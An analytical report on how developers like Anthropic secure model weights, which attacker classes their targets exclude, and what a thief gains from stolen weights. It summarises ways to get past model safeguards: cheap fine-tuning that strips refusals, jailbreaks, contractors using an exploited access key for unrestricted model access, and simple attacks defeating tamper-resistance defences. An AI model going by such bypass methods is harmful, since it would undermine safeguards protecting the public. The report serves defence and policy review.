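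In version 2.2, the exclusions applied only to theft. The Deployment Standard had no list of excluded attackers. Anthropic required red-teaming to show that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. A reader could have thought that the classifiers and monitoring were meant to hold against state programmes, even if the weight security was not, but that reading has not been possible since February 2026.

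So improving weight security, even to SL5, would not be enough to bring these attackers into the combined bound. Anthropic would also have to show that a state's scientists could not get the same help through ordinary accounts.

Insiders can also misuse a hosted model without stealing its weights, because some have ways around the safeguards that customers face. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes one such case from Anthropic's August 2026 report. A few contractors found an exploit that gave them an access key for Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and could then hold unrestricted conversations with it. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low.

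Anthropic also changed its reason for the exclusions. In version 2.2, it excluded the states and the ten or so non-state actors because further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. In February 2026, it said that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would take security investments beyond what it had achieved.

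Both reasons could be true, but they affect a misuse argument very differently. If a model would not help a state do harm, it matters little whether that state steals it, as long as the state keeps the copy to itself. If the developer cannot stop the state, the argument has a gap, and someone has to find out what the state would gain from the model.

The 2025 reason depends on a test, so a reviewer should ask for the result for the model under review. A pass on an older model is not evidence about a newer one. Anthropic planned to check that a model fell well short of a higher threshold, at which it could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The company defined this as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approach the abilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Testers had to assume that jailbreaks and theft were possible,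 and to test versions of the model without the safety training that might hide its abilities.

The February report also describes the excluded states in two ways. In section 7.6, Anthropic excludes state programmes that specifically target it. In section 7.8, on weight security, it excludes state attackers with abilities such as building new zero-day attacks, and it describes ASL-3 as protection against non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders. Version 2.2 clearly covered an attack in which a state sweeps thousands of companies with well-known tools and happens to get into Anthropic, but the February wording leaves it unclear whether that attack is covered. Where two passages differ, the cautious reading excludes any attacker that either passage excludes.

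The target also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 required ASL-3 protections in February 2026, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. Anyone making a misuse argument for Haiku 4.5 would therefore need separate evidence that the ASL-3 target applied to it.

### What had changed by August 2026

Anthropic had meanwhile rewritten its policy and planned to defend against state attackers at the higher capability thresholds. In version 2.2, it said that a model able to accelerate AI research dramatically would require at least ASL-4 security, which "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". It also expected to require ASL-4 for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes.

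In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic uses ASLs only to describe its current protections. For future models, it prefers to specify what kind of safety argument a developer should make and which actors the argument should address. The policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which include RAND's SL4. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused to build strong protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

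Anthropic's own plans are less demanding. For models that could help people make known types of chemical or biological weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could help a well-resourced team develop new types, it plans protections at least as strong, applied to more kinds of use. The minimum level of security is therefore the same at both thresholds, although the attackers at the second are much stronger.

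These plans name the protections without repeating which attackers those protections are not meant to stop. That information is in a risk report, so someone who read only the plans could miss that ASL-3 doesn't cover state attackers.

Once AI can automate research on a large scale, Anthropic plans to complete "moonshot" projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company chose two such projects and began work on them by April 2026. The plan commits Anthropic to research, and a misuse argument cannot rely on the resulting protections until they exist.

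Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, as Constantin reported. According to Mowshowitz, the company was still taking only ASL-3 precautions with its weights, and state attackers were still out of scope. But it now had an internal model, called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it did not plan to release. Mowshowitz thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and therefore objects to excluding state attackers. Even if excluding them was reasonable for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, that is little evidence that it is reasonable for Model 2.

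*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on what the August report says about hacking, finds that concern about cyberattacks drove more of the report's changes, including changes to the appendix on weight security, than anything else did. Yet cyberattacks are not among the four threats in Anthropic's policy and have no threshold of their own.

Because the threshold is missing, anyone writing a misuse argument about cyberattacks would have to make a separate case for leaving states out. Anthropic's 2025 reason for excluding them came from a standard whose triggers were CBRN weapons and AI research, so it does not show that a state would gain little from a model that is good at finding software flaws. A state hacking unit may be both the attacker most able to steal such a model and one of those best placed to use it.

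### The target from 2025 to 2026

The table shows how Anthropic described its target in each document. The ASL-4 row gives a plan for a standard the company had not yet specified.

| Statement | Attackers included | Attackers excluded | Capability that triggers it | RAND level named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 security, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Most opportunistic attackers | No list | None; baseline for all models | No |
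| ASL-3 security, version 2.1 (March 2025) | Criminals, terrorists, hacktivists, corporate spies, most insiders, untargeted state programmes | State programmes that target Anthropic; about ten non-state actors; highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | Significant help with CBRN weapons for people with basic technical training; or doing a junior AI researcher's job | No |
| ASL-3 security, version 2.2 (May 2025) | As above, but only insiders who cannot get access to systems that process weights | As above, plus all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | As above | No |
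| ASL-4 security, as planned in version 2.2 | State-level attackers | Not specified | Dramatic acceleration of AI research; expected also for substantial help to state weapons programmes | No |
| ASL-3, risk report (February 2026) | Most non-state attackers; unsophisticated insiders | State programmes that target Anthropic; about ten non-state actors; sophisticated insiders. All apply to misuse as well as theft | Meaningful help with a priority threat if the model were fully accessible | No |
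| Company plans, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Those that ASL-3 covers | Those that ASL-3 excludes | Help with known or new chemical or biological weapons | No; SL4 appears only in the industry recommendations |

### Turning the wording into adversary classes

The last step is to translate the security target into adversary classes. The February 2026 wording covers a lone novice and a novice who hires an ordinary professional hacker. It excludes a state-backed team that goes after Anthropic and a priority operation by a top state, both of which are also out of scope on the hosted route.

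A funded criminal or terrorist group is harder to place. It is in scope if it breaks in from outside with ordinary methods. If it bribes an engineer who can request access to the weights, the group is in scope but the engineer is not, and the wording does not settle whether their joint attack is. The cautious choice is to treat the group and the engineer together as a separate class and exclude it. The target then supports, at most, a claim about criminal and terrorist groups that cannot build new zero-day attacks and have no help from anyone with access to the weights.

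That statement covers theft by these groups, but not secondary spread to them.

If a developer names a RAND level, the reader can look up which attackers that level is meant to stop, then check for exceptions. A developer that claims SL3 but excludes staff with access to the weights is claiming only part of SL3. If the developer names only security measures or certificates, it has not said which attackers it expects to stop, and the writer needs evidence that connects those measures to particular classes of attacker. A phrase such as "industry-leading security" compares the developer with other companies without identifying any attackers.

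How firmly the developer commits to its target also matters. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment but reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections. In version 3.4, Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public goals and "not hard commitments". A misuse argument that cites a target should include any such conditions.

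A developer may deliberately leave some wording out of its public security target. Anthropic, for example, redacts parts of its public roadmap, partly to avoid giving attackers too much information about its current protections. This is sensible, but outside readers then cannot tell whether the developer has covered a missing class of attacker without saying so or has not covered it. Until the developer or a reviewer with access to the full text clarifies this, the class should stay outside the bound.

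## Checking whether the security target is met

The combined bound depends on which attackers a developer can now stop, and these may be fewer than its security target covers. If a developer aims to stop OC3 attackers but half its staff can still copy the weights to a laptop, the bound should not include OC3. A reviewer therefore needs evidence about the current defences and has to work out which attackers each piece of evidence concerns.

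### What a reviewer can ask for

The simplest document is a control inventory, which lists the security measures around every copy of the weights and marks each as working, partly working or planned. The reviewer can compare it with the measures that RAND lists for each security level. Those measures are a minimum, so a developer missing even one SL3 measure can't claim full SL3, but having all of them does not prove that an OC3 attacker would fail. The inventory has to cover every copy because a thief will look for the least protected one, which might be on a partner's servers or in a forgotten test system.

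Companies often offer certificates as well. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires an organisation to assess its risks, choose controls and keep reviewing both.

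Both certificates are useful evidence about routine discipline, such as whether the company closes the accounts of people who leave. But the auditor doesn't test whether a given type of attacker, such as ten criminals with $1 million, could get the weights, so a company with both certificates could be at SL2 or SL4. The company also has a lot of influence over which systems the auditor examines, so a reviewer should ask whether those include the ones that hold weights.

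In a penetration test, the developer pays specialists to break into particular systems, usually over a few weeks and under agreed rules. An outside red team has more freedom. It might try any permitted method, including tricking staff, to copy a dummy file that the developer stores exactly as it stores the weights.

The test results apply to attackers about as strong as the testers. Suppose three testers work for four weeks, or 12 person-weeks. RAND's OC3 operation has ten people working for several months, which would be about 170 person-weeks over four months. If the testers fail to steal the weights, the developer has fair evidence that its security can stop OC2 attackers, but weak evidence that it can stop OC3 attackers.

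Unlike real attackers, red teams are also not allowed to bribe or threaten employees, and they cannot spend years placing an agent. A developer can partly make up for this by asking an employee who has access to the weights to try to get the dummy file out. Imitating a state is harder still. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that AI companies are recruiting former intelligence staff. They know how state operations work, but they no longer have a state's legal powers or access to intercepted communications.

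| Evidence | What it can show | Attackers it concerns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control inventory | Which measures are missing | The grades that those measures are meant to stop | A measure can exist and not work |
| SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | Whether the company follows its own procedures | No particular class | The systems examined may not hold weights |
| Penetration test | Flaws in particular systems | Usually up to OC2 | Short and narrow |
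| Outside red team | Whether a determined team can reach dummy weights | Up to OC3, with enough time, money and freedom | No real bribery, threats or planted agents |
| Exercise with an employee | Whether someone with access could take the weights | Insiders | Covers only the roles in the exercise |
| Bug bounty (rewards for reporting flaws) | Flaws that outsiders happen to find | Whoever takes part | Participants may never look for the weights |
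| Audit with internal access | Whether the inventory and test results are accurate | Those that the underlying evidence concerns | Depends on what the auditor may see |

A single break-in during a test proves that attackers of that strength can get in, while even many failed attempts leave considerable doubt about whether they can. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the probability that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten attempts, this probability stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 26%, so ten failed red teams can't rule out a one-in-four chance that the next attack works at the usual 5% significance level. Showing that *p* is below 1% by the same standard would take about 300 attempts that all fail.

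No developer will pay for 300 red teams, so a claim about strong attackers has to rest mainly on how the system works. For example, if the only connection out of a secure network carries at most 100 kilobytes a second, sending a terabyte of weights through it takes about 116 days. Engineers can check that limit directly. The developer then has to show that its staff would notice the traffic within that time and that no other way out exists.

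A reviewer should also ask what a company means by "red-teaming", because the word often refers to the hosted route. In October 2026, Anthropic marked its roadmap goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" as complete, ahead of its January 2027 deadline. It had built an automated system to attack its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with participants in its bug bounties. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 pairings of eight questions with three generations of classifier. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounties. This is good evidence about how well Anthropic can test its classifiers, but not about whether anyone can steal the weights.

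### The December 2026 reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the story. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has looked into how both companies protect themselves, supported the rating on the record, telling the newspaper that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

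Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) mentions RAND only as the creator of the scale, so the claim that RAND carried out the assessments comes from Anthropic's reply.

If Anthropic is right about the assessors' access, the rating is imprecise. Outside assessors can interview staff, read policies and probe internet-facing systems, but they usually cannot check who can open the weight files or whether a limit on outgoing data works. They could overlook a serious vulnerability as easily as a strong internal defence, so the objection does not show that the true security level is higher than the rating.

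Anthropic's own statements support part of the rating, because its target leaves out sophisticated insiders and so falls short of full SL3. Faisal also reports that Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that no frontier developer, including itself, had good enough security against sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks. The public evidence for OpenAI is thinner and comes from the two unnamed people and Rosen.

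"Just below SL3" does not identify which measures are missing, and a misuse argument depends on which ones they are. A criminal gang attacking from outside might still fail if the missing measures concern staff access, but might succeed if they concern the network. A reviewer who cannot get the list should treat SL2 as the highest supported level, so the argument's bound on the theft route covers only attackers up to OC2. A reviewer inside the company can ask for the list and check it against the route each class of attacker would take.

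The rating also applies to whole companies, while a misuse argument usually concerns one model. A company might guard its newest weights more closely than its older ones, or keep an unreleased model off the servers that customers reach.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, tested part of Anthropic's security. It told Anthropic that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) takes these details from the *Washington Post*, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report.

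Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Anthropic's Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said they did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. The researchers had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before they turned to its suppliers' software.

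Cathedral presented the result as proof of a severe mismatch between new attack methods and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated what the intrusion meant for national security. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug bounty by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

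Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the *Post*'s invitation and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. Linking outside applications to internal systems is a risk for every company, but he thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

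Cathedral and Anthropic both had reasons to describe the attack in ways that favored them. Cathedral sells protection against attacks like this one, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic filed papers for its stock market listing that same week.

The records could help a thief get closer to the weights, though the intrusion does not show that Cathedral could have taken them. A thief might learn from the messages which engineers work on the systems that hold weights, and guess from the salary details who would accept a bribe. A gang with these records has a better chance of recruiting a sophisticated insider, a type of attacker that Anthropic excludes from its security target.

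The rules of a test also matter. If Cathedral had stopped after its attempts on Anthropic's own software, the result would have been several days of failed attacks, which a developer could have presented as good news. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the testers were allowed to attack through suppliers.

OpenAI had a similar incident a month earlier. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* identifies the attackers as researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India. According to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, they broke in with Claude's help as part of a bug-hunting programme. Yildirim adds that the flaws exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts. This is again far from theft of the weights, but the team of three was much smaller than the team of ten that RAND assumes for OC3.

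### Why a level can lapse

A security level depends on attackers' capabilities as well as a company's defences, so a company can fall below the level it once reached without changing anything. This happens when AI agents raise an attacker to a higher grade of capability.

Suppose an OC3 operation needs 40 person-months of skilled work, or ten people working for four months. If AI agents can do 90% of it, four person-months remain, which two people can finish in two months. Once such agents exist, a developer at SL2 can no longer safely assume that this pair is unable to steal the weights. The combined bound therefore no longer covers them, even if the classifiers on the hosted model work as well as before.

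Anthropic has seen this change among people who misuse its models. In 2025 it reported that models' hacking abilities had doubled in six months on its tests. It also reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty targets. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, the way of working that Anthropic had first seen in the Chinese campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals.

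The operators included a hacktivist, criminals out for money and a state spy. Each kept up attacks on several victims at once, which a year earlier would have required many skilled people. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, also mentions a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws.

Two of the cases are directly relevant to the defences around weights. In the first, criminals broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Cathedral also reached Anthropic through its suppliers, so real criminals are already using the kind of route that worked there. In the second, a Russian espionage operation used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malicious software, and to rebuild the software whenever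 a product detected it until that product missed it.

The Russian case suggests that some defences will become ineffective sooner than others. A product that recognises known malware becomes less useful when attackers can rebuild their malware automatically. A physical cap on outgoing data does not need to recognise malware, so it should stay effective for longer, though attackers may still find a way around it. A reviewer can check the control inventory for measures that depend on attackers being slow or short of staff.

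Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable, and says they are not typical. It sees only attackers who use its models, and the victims it describes included governments, airlines and software companies, many of them probably easier targets than a leading AI developer. So the cases are good evidence that weaker attackers have moved up RAND's scale, but not that they could get past SL3. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, so attackers who gained unrestricted use of models like those could probably do more.

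Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, notes that the important recent hacks have caused little damage because red teams and well-meaning researchers carried out most of them. Mowshowitz expects that to end at some point.

A developer's security level can also fall as the developer grows. Every new data centre, cloud partner or business application adds people and machines through which an attacker might reach the weights. In October 2026 Anthropic added security goals for its physical data centres and for the platforms its models run on, because it was building more of its own data centres.

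In its roadmap, Anthropic commits to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as they are now, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". A misuse argument depends on those protections being effective, so its writer has to keep renewing the evidence that they are. It helps to date each piece of security evidence and list the events that would require checking it again, such as any company releasing a model that is much better at hacking, a new site holding weights, or a break-in through a supplier.

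### What it costs to go higher

To defend against states, AI companies would have to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen set out these steps and warned that they could slow model development. Researchers who train a model on an isolated network cannot simply download new software or work from home, and rivals who accept weaker security avoid those delays.

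In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It postponed the first phase of its research on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September and moved people to ordinary hardening, which it expected to bring larger safety benefits sooner.

By 19 October, Anthropic had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security practices and had looked into the slowest changes it would need to make to run without outside connections. Most of the effort went into running real workloads in the prototypes to measure how much these practices would reduce productivity, but Anthropic has not published a figure. It did not focus on equally strict physical security. It also listed the controls it would need and began to introduce them in its working systems.

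Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. It does not say which models, or whether paying customers will use them. Until it does, a reviewer cannot assume that a public chatbot has this stronger protection.

A second research project produced a prototype that detects tampering with the model's output by checking whether the outputs Anthropic sends out come from a particular set of weights. A check like this might also make it harder to smuggle weights out disguised as ordinary answers, but Anthropic does not present it as a defence against theft.

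The main security goal in the roadmap is broader hardening by 1 July 2027. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. The public version of the goal doesn't specify a RAND level or a class of attacker, so meeting it would not by itself extend the combined bound to any more attackers. Anthropic describes security as a matter of the weakest link, and even if it completes nine-tenths of the list, a state can still get in through a weakness that the remaining improvements would have fixed. A reviewer would need to know which improvements were missing and which attackers could exploit their absence.

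The date could also be too late. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. If a system that capable arrives in February and the hardening finishes on schedule in July, Anthropic will have spent five months protecting far more valuable weights with unfinished defences.

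Companies may be unable to reach SL4 or SL5 alone, even with enough money and willpower. Rosen called for the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with them. Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, put more of the responsibility on the companies, telling the *Financial Times* that they could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". The two proposals are compatible, because a company can be slow to spend on security and also lack information that only a government has.

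## Working out what an attacker gains from stolen weights

Until a developer can stop states and its own staff from stealing weights, the writer of a misuse argument has to ask what those attackers would gain from a copy. For a given attacker and a given harm:

gain = p(stolen) − p(otherwise)

Here p(stolen) is the attacker's chance of causing the harm with the stolen model, and p(otherwise) is their chance with everything else they could use, including their own experts, the hosted model and any free model. An attacker who could have succeeded anyway gains nothing from stealing even a very capable model.

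### Misuse on the attacker's own machines

An attacker who has a copy of the weights on their own machines can run the model without the API safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The same is true of the open-weight models that Hadley discusses in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), so research on those models is the best public evidence about what a thief could do.

A thief also risks much less with each jailbreak attempt than a customer does. When a customer tries to jailbreak the hosted model, a failed attempt may lead to a ban, and a successful one may show the developer a jailbreak to patch. A thief can try thousands of wordings overnight with no risk of either.

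The remaining obstacle is the model's trained refusals, which further training can remove cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists older results, including one in which researchers removed the refusals of a model with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) for less than $200 of computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 attack that removed a model's refusals with ten training examples for less than $0.20. That attack went through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so an attacker does not always need the weights. But a developer can screen the training examples customers submit, as Anthropic does, and it cannot screen the ones a thief uses on stolen weights.

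Those models were much smaller than today's best, and larger models cost more to retrain. But even at a thousand times the price, retraining would cost $200,000 instead of $200, which an OC3 operation could afford.

Most of the model's ability probably survives when a thief removes its refusal training, because that training mainly changes whether the model answers and has less effect on what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Jailbreaks often reduce ability more. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that most of the jailbreaks it had found seemed to make the model less capable, sometimes substantially. A thief may therefore get better help than a customer who uses a jailbreak.

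Anthropic has also tested how much a model without safeguards helps people plan a biological weapon. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring one. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. All of them still made critical errors. Opus 4 dates from May 2025, so the result probably understates what a current model would add. But Anthropic made the version without safeguards itself, and a thief might make a worse one.

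### What it takes to run the model

A thief also needs computers with enough memory to hold the weights. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a useful stand-in for a stolen model because its size is public. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion at a time. The news site Forkast reports that the download is about 1.56 terabytes (TB), or roughly 4.5 bits per parameter. A developer might store a model this size at 16 bits per parameter, which would take 5.6 TB. Anthropic describes its own weights as "multi-terabyte".

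An H200, a common type of AI chip (GPU), has 141 gigabytes of memory. If the model needs another 20% for working data, the number of GPUs is:

N = file size × 1.2 ÷ 0.141 TB

GPUs usually come in servers of eight, so the table rounds up to whole servers. The assumed prices are $4 an hour to rent a GPU and $40,000 to buy one, including its share of the server.

| | Compressed file | 16-bit file |
|---|---|---|
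| File size | 1.56 TB | 5.6 TB |
| Memory needed | 1.87 TB | 6.72 TB |
| GPUs | 16 | 48 |
| Rent for 30 days | $46,000 | $138,000 |
| Purchase | $640,000 | $1.9 million |

A thief could compress the larger file, usually with some loss of quality. They could also keep most of the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper but much slower. That speed may be enough for someone who wants five answers a day. Fine-tuning the whole model takes several times as much memory as running it, but methods that train only a small addition to the model need less.

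The engineering effort is harder to estimate. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.5*, the documentation for an earlier Moonshot model, lists three public programs that can run it. Someone who steals a closed model gets no such instructions unless they also steal the developer's serving code, the software that loads the weights and turns requests into answers. Without that code, the thief has to work out how the pieces of the model fit together. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and mixes two kinds of attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another. A thief who guessed these details wrong might get nonsense. This obstacle is temporary, because once someone has working code, it is easy to copy along with the weights.

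In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect these demands to concentrate the risk from the largest open models among well-resourced actors. That seems right for the first person who has to get a stolen model working, but less so for people who receive it later.

Of the four example classes, the two state classes could easily meet all of these needs. A funded criminal or terrorist group with $1 million could pay for the computing, but might have to hire engineers who have run large models or rely on AI agents to write the code.

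A lone novice could not do the engineering, but money is a weaker barrier than it looks. A novice who needed 100 answers could rent 16 GPUs for two hours a day over 20 days, for about $2,560 at the assumed price. If someone else had already prepared the model and written the instructions, a determined novice might manage to run it. If that person also ran it as a service, the novice would need only an internet connection.

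### Protections meant to survive a theft

A developer can try to build a model that stays safe even if it is stolen. The most promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less hidden knowledge for a thief to recover.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about dangerous biology. The stricter of their two filters removed 8–9% of documents. They tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant biology text, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models' performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer.

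The attack took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost $136 at the price assumed above. A model that uses 104 billion parameters at a time needs about 15 times as much computation per token, so the same attack on it might cost around $2,000. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can defeat a cheap attack, but it provides little evidence about whether filtering would stop an OC3 group that spends $100,000 or a state with its own collection of weapons research.

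O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when given one. Circuit breaking, another method, which disrupts the way a model processes harmful text, prevented this. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages defeated every defence they tested.

The researchers note that a model adds less for someone who can find the right documents, because that person can read them without it. This argument is more convincing for a trained biologist than for a novice who cannot understand the papers. The tests also used exam-style questions to measure knowledge, so they did not measure how well a model could guide someone through months of laboratory work.

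*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested a filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of only about 30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exams and was ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

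A thief starts from a model that already understands language and related science, so the figure of 7,000 does not mean that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times as much computing. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but Kimi K3 has more than 1,500 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment.

Both experiments used small attack budgets, so they do not contradict Anthropic's view that a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo the company's removal of dangerous training data.

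Filtering training data offers much less protection against cyberattacks than against biological attacks. A developer can leave out papers on enhancing viruses and still sell a good general assistant, but such an assistant has to know programming, which is also most of what a model needs to attack computers.

Unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge after the main training, is weaker. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* explains why. Fine-tuning changes a model by following gradients, which show how to adjust each weight to fit new examples. For one small step of size η, the rise in a forbidden ability is at most about:

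η × L × G

L is how sharply the ability responds to changes in the weights, and G is the part of the gradient that pushes towards the ability. Ordinary unlearning lowers the ability at the time of release but can leave G large, so a thief can quickly raise the ability again by training the model.

The researchers applied several unlearning methods to a model with two billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on the forbidden subject. Fine-tuning raised a score for how much of the target text the model could reproduce from 0.112 to 0.326 with one method and from 0.032 to 0.257 with another. Their method, gradient sealing, is meant to make G small by pushing selected parts of the network into a range where they barely respond to training. It resisted fine-tuning better than the older methods.

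A defence can work against the attacks its designers anticipated and fail against others. Some developers of tamper-resistant training, for example, simulate hostile fine-tuning while they train the model, so that its refusals survive real attempts to remove them. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simple, well-known attacks on small models with two such defences raised the share of harmful requests the models answered from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Gradient sealing is newer, so researchers outside the team that developed it have had less time to attack it.

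None of these results would justify extending the combined bound to OC3 attackers based only on protections in the weights. Those protections may still delay a less skilled attacker who has a copy. To claim that delay, a developer should attack its own model with the budget, data and skill of that class of attacker and report how much ability the attack restores. Tse and colleagues recommend such tests before any open-weight release, because ordinary questioning shows only what a model does before anyone has altered it.

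### How a state's theft can arm a small group

A small group does not have to break into an AI company if someone else has already done so. Tse and colleagues warn that a skilled team can strip the safeguards from an open model once and re-release it to people who could not have done the work themselves. A team that stole a model's weights could do the same.

Suppose a state steals a model in an OC5 operation, and its engineers remove the refusals and write the serving code. A contractor then copies the result and sells it to a terrorist group. The group doesn't need to be able to break into the developer, and it needs little engineering skill, because the state has already done that work. Even if the developer's security could easily have stopped the group from stealing the model itself, it would not stop the group from getting the model this way.

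States have lost control of dangerous technology before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to come from the US National Security Agency. Within months, attackers had used one of them in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which disrupted hospitals and companies around the world. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s for Pakistan's nuclear programme, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Weights are easier to pass on than centrifuges, because the buyer gets a complete working copy.

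Still, a state has strong reasons to keep a stolen model to itself. Sharing it would give away an advantage and might reveal the theft, after which the developer could fix the vulnerability and the developer's government could retaliate. A terrorist group might also use the model against the state that supplied it. This risk is an especially strong reason not to share when the model could help make biological weapons, since an epidemic can spread back to the supplying state even if the group attacks somewhere else.

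Other circumstances make spread more likely:

- **Need for money.** A state under heavy sanctions may sell what it steals. It could sell access and keep the file, which would let it choose its customers and cut them off.
- **Allies and proxies.** A state that already arms militias or criminal hackers might give them a model for cyberattacks, while refusing any help with pathogens.
- **Wish to do damage.** If a state is far behind in AI, it may prefer to publish the weights, so that the developer loses its lead and its customers.
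- **Many copies.** Each laboratory, ministry or company that receives the model adds people who could leak it, and each could itself be hacked.

These circumstances differ between states, so any estimate of the probability of secondary spread should name the likely thieves.

Anthropic expects that it could notice and shut down a widely available copy. This is plausible for a public website in a cooperative country, but a shutdown would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. A private handover to one group would be harder to notice, and neither of the two theft routes in Anthropic's February report is such a handover.

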